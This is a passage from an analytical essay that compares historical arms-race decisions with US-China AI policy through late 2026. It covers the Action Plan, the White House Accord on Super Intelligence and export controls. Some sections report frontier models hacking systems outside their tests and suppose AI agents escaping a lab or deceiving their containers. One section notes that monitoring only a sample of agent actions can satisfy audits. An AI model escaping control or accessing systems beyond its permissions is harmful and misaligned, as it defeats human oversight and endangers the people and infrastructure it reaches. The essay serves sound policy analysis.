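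Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead. Within months of taking office, his administration knew that the United States was ahead, but it kept building missiles. In a speech on deterrence, McNamara (1967) counted 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines. He also defended the principle behind them, that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". The website Weapons and Warfare summarises his explanation that the Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and the United States could not be sure that they wouldn't. Kennedy himself had asked why the country needed so many. The historian Tim Naftali describes the answer as political, since no one wanted to take the blame if the Soviets later pulled ahead.

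In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. He wanted to reassure allies and show Khrushchev that Washington did not feel weak. Naftali argues that the speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff and made him fear that the Americans would now use their superiority against him, so he put pressure on them around the world. Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

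A defender of McNamara can point to the Soviet build-up that followed. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says American estimates in the 1960s tended to be too low because analysts did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the American force. Either the American build-up was wise insurance against a Soviet one that was coming anyway, or it helped to cause it. Kaplan mentions both possibilities, and the number of missiles each side eventually built does not show which is right.

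### The one-percent doctrine and Iraq

In November 2001 American officials were investigating Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

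Expected-value reasoning would also justify acting on a 1% chance of a nuclear attack, but it would limit the spending. If an attack would do $1 trillion of harm and a measure would certainly prevent it, the measure is worth up to $10 billion when the chance is 1%. Someone who treats the chance as a certainty would pay up to $1 trillion, a hundred times as much. The doctrine also leads to contradictory conclusions when the response is dangerous. A war nearly always has at least a 1% chance of ending in disaster, so a government following the doctrine would have to treat that disaster as certain too.

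The administration presented Iraq as more than a 1% risk. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. Even then, the State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the nuclear case compelling, and Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes at the centre of it were for ordinary rockets. UN inspectors returned in November. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons wanted months more. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

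The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Meanwhile, he left some doubt about whether he still had weapons, largely to deter Iran, and Washington took his evasiveness as evidence that he was hiding them.

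The war was mainly a failure of intelligence, and Cheney's remark about Pakistani scientists does not fully explain it. But a rule like his makes good intelligence much less useful. If a 1% chance is enough to justify war, an inspector who lowers the estimate from 70% to 10% does not change the decision. Only proof that there are no weapons would change it, and inspectors can rarely prove that about a whole country.

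President George W. Bush said after the report came out that he had still been right to act. His government now put more weight on removing a dictator and building a democracy as reasons for the war. American troops stayed until the end of 2011, and more than 4,000 of them died, along with well over 100,000 Iraqis. Within weeks of the invasion, North Korea's government announced that Iraq had shown that disarming under inspection invites an attack and that only a powerful deterrent prevents one. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

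### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. The country had been developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax since the Second World War. Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, although American intelligence about the Soviet programme was poor and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive option.

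Nixon's advisers also had worst cases in mind. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear ones. But biological weapons were potentially cheap, and poorer countries might learn from American research how to make one that could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. The United States had little to gain from the technology and a lot to lose if it spread. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons internationally, opened for signature in 1972 but had no system of inspections.

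The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on smallpox and antibiotic-resistant plague. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

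Of the four cases, this one best supports distrust of one-sided restraint. The United States stopped, but its rival cheated for about twenty years on a treaty that had no inspections. This gives reason to doubt that China would copy an American pause in AI out of goodwill.

Restraint did not leave the United States defenceless against the Soviet Union, however. Nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and the people the Soviet programme is known to have killed were mostly Soviet citizens. Washington expanded its biological defences in the 1980s but did not resume making biological weapons, and a larger stock of American anthrax would probably have added little to its security. Sceptics correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would cheat, but they were wrong to think this would make American restraint a mistake. This precedent is less reassuring for AI if superintelligence would give its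 owner a decisive strategic advantage, because nuclear deterrence might then fail. It applies better to a limited slowdown by a country that keeps strong defences.

Many Soviet officials also thought they were the ones being careful. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed in a secret American programme, despite years of official denials, until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, has written that American double agents encouraged such beliefs with planted stories.

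### What the cases have in common

American officials overestimated the German bomb programme, the Soviet missile force of 1961 and Iraq's weapons, but they underestimated the later Soviet missile force and the Soviet biological programme. Assuming the worst would have been right about Soviet biological weapons and badly wrong about Iraq, so a government that adds a safety margin to every estimate will not necessarily do better. It can improve its chances by gathering better evidence before it commits itself. Satellites and site visits settled questions that years of argument about an enemy's character had not.

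Satellites could count missile bases because the bases were large and looked different from anything else. Harmless and dangerous AI training runs look alike from outside, so the nearest equivalent would be inspectors with access to the computers.

Programmes also proved much easier to start than to stop. By the time a fear proved unfounded, thousands of people had jobs, budgets and reputations that depended on the work, and they could usually find another reason to continue it. AI companies may be even harder to stop because they also have customers. OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship run by DeepMind, but the company would be unlikely to close if they stopped fearing it. The American biological weapons programme did end, because Nixon ordered a review of what the weapons were for and few people outside the military had a good answer. A government that proposes a "Manhattan Project"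 for AI could follow that example by stating at the start what evidence about its rivals would lead it to slow down.

Rivals also misread each other's precautions. Khrushchev bluffed because he felt weak, and Saddam was secretive partly because he feared Iran. Both made themselves less safe, because Washington mistook signs of weakness for signs of aggression. In most models of racing, each side can see what the other is doing, or at least knows what it doesn't know, but in these cases leaders were often confident and wrong.

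### How far the comparison goes

Four cases cannot show how often worst-case reasoning fails. Writers who want to warn against races choose the ones that turned out to be mistaken, and other cases would give a different impression. In January 1950, President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, partly because the Soviets might build one. The Soviets were already working on it and had tested a full-scale design by 1955. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes the milder claim that some sprints for new weapons are justified, but that leaders should soberly study a rival's abilities and intentions before starting one.

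Hindsight also makes these decisions look easier than they were. In 1942, for example, Allied leaders could not check the German archives. Leaders should be judged on whether they used the evidence they had, looked for more when they could, and changed course when new evidence arrived. The start of the Manhattan Project does well by that standard, but the invasion of Iraq does badly because it cut the weapons inspections short.

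Ord warns that the atomic bomb is an imperfect guide to newer technologies. The world is not in a total war now, as it was then, and companies may do much of the work that governments did. AI also has enormous civilian uses, so a country that stopped developing it would give up much more than the United States did when Nixon ended its offensive biological weapons program.

The largest difference is that superintelligence, unlike earlier weapons, might act against the country that built it. A missile stays in its silo until someone launches it. A germ can escape from a laboratory, as one did in Sverdlovsk, but it cannot plan or deceive the people trying to contain it. Apart from the danger of war, surplus weapons were often only a waste of money. A country that built superintelligence because it wrongly believed a rival was close behind would have taken on the risk of the system acting against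 it when there was no race to win.

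## What governments have done with these arguments

Most of the evidence about why governments act on AI comes from officials' public statements, and some officials have reasons to sound alarmed. Historians can use archives to check the fears behind older weapons programmes. American officials have mostly responded to the fear of Chinese domination by calling for faster AI development. In response to the risk of losing control of AI, they have asked companies to take precautions without asking them to slow down.

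### From a Manhattan Project to an Action Plan

The boldest official proposal to build AI faster came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. Its first recommendation in November 2024 was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Congress would fund multi-year contracts with companies that build AI models and data centres, and the Defense Department would give AI projects priority for scarce supplies.

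Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company. He told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that the first countries to exploit fast technological change can shift the global balance of power. This is a fairly mild form of the rival-first argument, since losing first place is bad for a great power but need not be a catastrophe. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. The Commission attached no safety conditions to its recommendation.

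The comparison with the Manhattan Project outlasted the proposal. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and called it comparable in urgency and ambition. But the mission uses AI and government data to speed up scientific research, and reaching AGI before China is not its stated purpose.

By then the administration had its own strategy, the July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than private companies. Under the plan, agencies were to remove regulations that held AI back, speed up permits for data centres, help American companies sell AI to allies, and steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws.

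GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes the plan's justification as both a national security and an economic imperative. In the plan's opening statement, Trump wrote that AI could "reshape the global balance of power, spark entirely new industries" and change how people live and work. The plan is mostly about ordinary rivalry, since nearly all of it would still make sense to someone certain that AI could never be catastrophic.

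The plan mentions catastrophic risks in a few places. It warns that frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, and it asks the Commerce Department to test models for such dangers. It also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them. These measures are sensible, but the administration presented them as things to do while speeding up AI development and did not ask whether speeding it up would make the dangers worse.

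Vice President JD Vance came closer to the argument from catastrophe. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race with China ends with AI taking over. Douthat asked whether the government might have to pause. Vance said he didn't know, because if China carried on, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This is the clearest case of a senior official weighing the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of domination by China.

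### Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown

The question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei and others called for a slower pace. Bessent ruled out a pause, citing China, and Trump gave a different reason. He said a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI, according to the headline of a 14 September New York Times article that Rendall and colleagues cite.

In that answer, Trump concedes that AI needs to be controlled. But he relies on his own judgement, which a rival government cannot inspect and the next president may not share. If the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, Chinese leaders would need a more dependable assurance than Trump's confidence in himself.

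Trump then hosted Xi Jinping in Washington for three days. When the visit ended on 26 September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The visit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

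The channel could help keep an accident from starting a war. Suppose that AI agents escape from an American laboratory and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and might think the US government was behind it. A quick and credible call from Washington could prevent them from retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, for a similar reason. But a hotline doesn't make accidents less likely or require either country to slow its AI development.

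Cooperation did not go much further that month. Within a week, The Star reported in the headline of *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) that he had turned down such proposals "despite Xi summit progress". On 4 October, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that a new body under the director of national intelligence would include Vance and Bessent. Both had already cited China as a reason not to pause, or at least to hesitate before doing so.

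The new body's name reflects a change in official American terminology. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term includes ordinary chatbots, so when American officials report an agreement about super intelligence, they may only mean AI in general.

### What the White House Accord commits anyone to

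On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia sent their chief executives, Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors "the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It makes sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
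2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The wording comes from Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes the document at length. The first layer puts alignment into a statement the president signed, which matters because his administration's AI strategy had been about dominance. The clause on hacking probably reflects the summer's accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that three of the six companies had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside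 the tests.

However, the signatories left each company to decide how strict its controls should be. If a company chooses to monitor one in every thousand actions its agents take, an auditor who confirms that it does so will find the control "operating as intended", even if the agents could do great damage in the other 999. None of the four layers contains a deadline, a penalty or a limit on how fast a company may develop its models.

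Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the companies had already adopted some of these practices, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that such practices did not always work. Independent auditors and board committees might have made a bigger difference at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that executives there had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

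Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. The Federal Trade Commission might still act against a company that ignored it, because the commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, but that would be an indirect way to enforce a safety standard.

The signatories added that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and treated the job as done. The accord may make a law easier to pass, because six companies have accepted its main ideas, but it may also give opponents an excuse to wait.

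OpenAI's decision to bring in outside evaluators is ambiguous evidence for Anthropic's Race to the Top, because both companies had already signed an accord that called for independent assessment. OpenAI probably acted partly to follow Anthropic, partly to keep its promise to the president and partly to repair its reputation. The accord alone does not explain why OpenAI's agreements with the evaluators went further than the third layer required.

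### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish basic safety rules and discussed superintelligence without defining the term. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

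Bessent gave the most specific account of what Trump and Xi had agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in a television interview the next day, he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. The first of these promises would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not.

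The Chinese account is different again. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries a report by the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi calls for more coordination on AI's security risks and says AI must always remain under human control. In the same report, Trump lists super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Xinhua mentions neither guardrails nor a promise about military decisions. The two governments may have agreed on more than Xinhua reported, but an outsider cannot tell from these accounts what would count as either side breaking the agreement.

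In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the new understanding extends that principle to other military decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect even the narrower rule. The Soviet Union automated part of the decision to launch with a system known as the "dead hand", and a weaker state that is losing ground might want something similar. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race speeds up the automation of warfare and leaves people less time to decide in a crisis. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still "involved", but may add very little judgement.

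Neither leader agreed to slow AI development. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He was applying the rival-first argument to a present danger, but the argument is weak if the Chinese models get their abilities by copying American ones.

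### Chips: slowing the rival

A country can increase its lead in AI by speeding up its own development or by slowing its rival's. Only speeding up makes the country's own dangerous systems arrive sooner. Someone worried about losing control of AI can therefore support export controls on advanced chips as a way to stay ahead, and Anthropic supports these controls.

The policy began under Biden, whose national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. When the Commerce Department restricted sales to China the next month, it cited Chinese military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. People could want to prevent these serious harms without believing in superintelligence.

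The Trump administration has cited the race to argue both for selling chips to China and for withholding them. In July 2025, it let the chipmaker Nvidia resume some sales to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.

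Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, argues in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) that the sales are a sign of bad faith, because a government that really feared China would not arm it. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI regulation, but his point is a good one. An official who believed that a Chinese superintelligence would end American freedom would be very reluctant to sell China the means to build one in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Lutnick's argument makes more sense if the goal is market share. It could also make sense to someone who thought that China would soon build good chips anyway, since selling it older ones would then do little harm and might delay its own chip industry.

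Bessent's remarks in November do not fit that second reading very well. He said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the sales have not made China dependent. His estimate also weakens his case against slowing down, because a lead of many years in chips would leave plenty of time for caution.

Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new controls could test the fragile détente between the United States and China. If Chinese leaders conclude that Washington means to keep China permanently behind, they will be less willing to accept any agreement that preserves the present order.

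### Who spread the idea of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the language of an AI race before most governments had adopted it. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of having one and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes people in different countries less willing to cooperate and leaves less room to discuss carefully what AI should be for. It can also start a real race by persuading each side that the other has begun. They did not try to measure these possible effects.

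Eight years later, Rendall and colleagues wrote that a narrative of an AI race had taken hold in the United States. One of their sources, *When the chips are down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, April 2026), describes people in the technology industry as "power brokers" in the supposed race. The industry's leaders have used the language of a race themselves. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

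Hyams goes further and calls the China argument a "self-serving con". In his account, investors such as Marc Andreessen used to say that delaying AI would cost lives, found that voters disliked this, and switched to the China argument. The sequence is doubtful, because Andreessen made both arguments in 2023. Hyams's point about interests is stronger, since many of the people who say that America must not slow down would lose money if it did. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

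### Whether the wording changes minds

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, partly to test how language affects the public. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, a message about the risks of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or nothing. Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

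On average, people weakly agreed with both investing and cooperating, but those who had read about the risks of an arms race agreed significantly more with cooperating. The results suggest that many Americans had no settled view and did not see the two policies as opposites, which gives political leaders some freedom to choose either.

In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about the present harms throughout.

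Both experiments show that a short message can move opinion a little, at least for a few minutes. Neither tested how people react to hearing both sides for years, as they would in a real debate. Zhang and Dafoe also did their survey four years before ChatGPT, when few people had used anything like it. A voter who becomes more worried about extinction could support a slowdown or, after hearing Vance's question about China, a faster programme.

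### From rhetoric to decisions

It is harder to tell whether talk of a race has changed what governments do. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for the Action Plan, warning that the American lead over China was narrowing and asking for relief from state AI laws and the right to train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI wrote that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not.

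The published plan contained nothing on copyright and a weaker measure against state laws than OpenAI had requested. In January, two months before OpenAI wrote, Trump had ordered officials to write a plan for "global AI dominance", so the plan's partial match with OpenAI's requests may not reflect the company's influence. OpenAI may have adopted the president's language because it expected him to like it. It could have influenced him earlier and in private, but the documents do not show this.

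Votes in Congress are better evidence, because they show how the race argument fared against organised opposition. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would help China win. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Many senators were worried about children's safety and states' rights, and fear of China did not outweigh those concerns. In December Trump pursued much the same goal through an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He justified the order by saying that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy".

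The race argument also failed when it was used to support restricting a powerful company. The GAIN AI Act, from Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final version.

Two US senators have also cited the danger of losing control of AI and used it to argue for a check on the speed of development. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to let the Energy Department test their most advanced systems for loss of control and other dangers before release.

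In these cases the race argument worked best when it supported something the administration or the industry already wanted. It did not get the moratorium through the Senate or stop Nvidia from selling chips to China. A few cases from one country cannot establish a rule, and officials may have fears they do not discuss in public. But if fear of a catastrophe from China were driving American policy, the government would probably have been stricter about chips from the start and tried harder to stop American companies from losing control of the systems meant to win the race.
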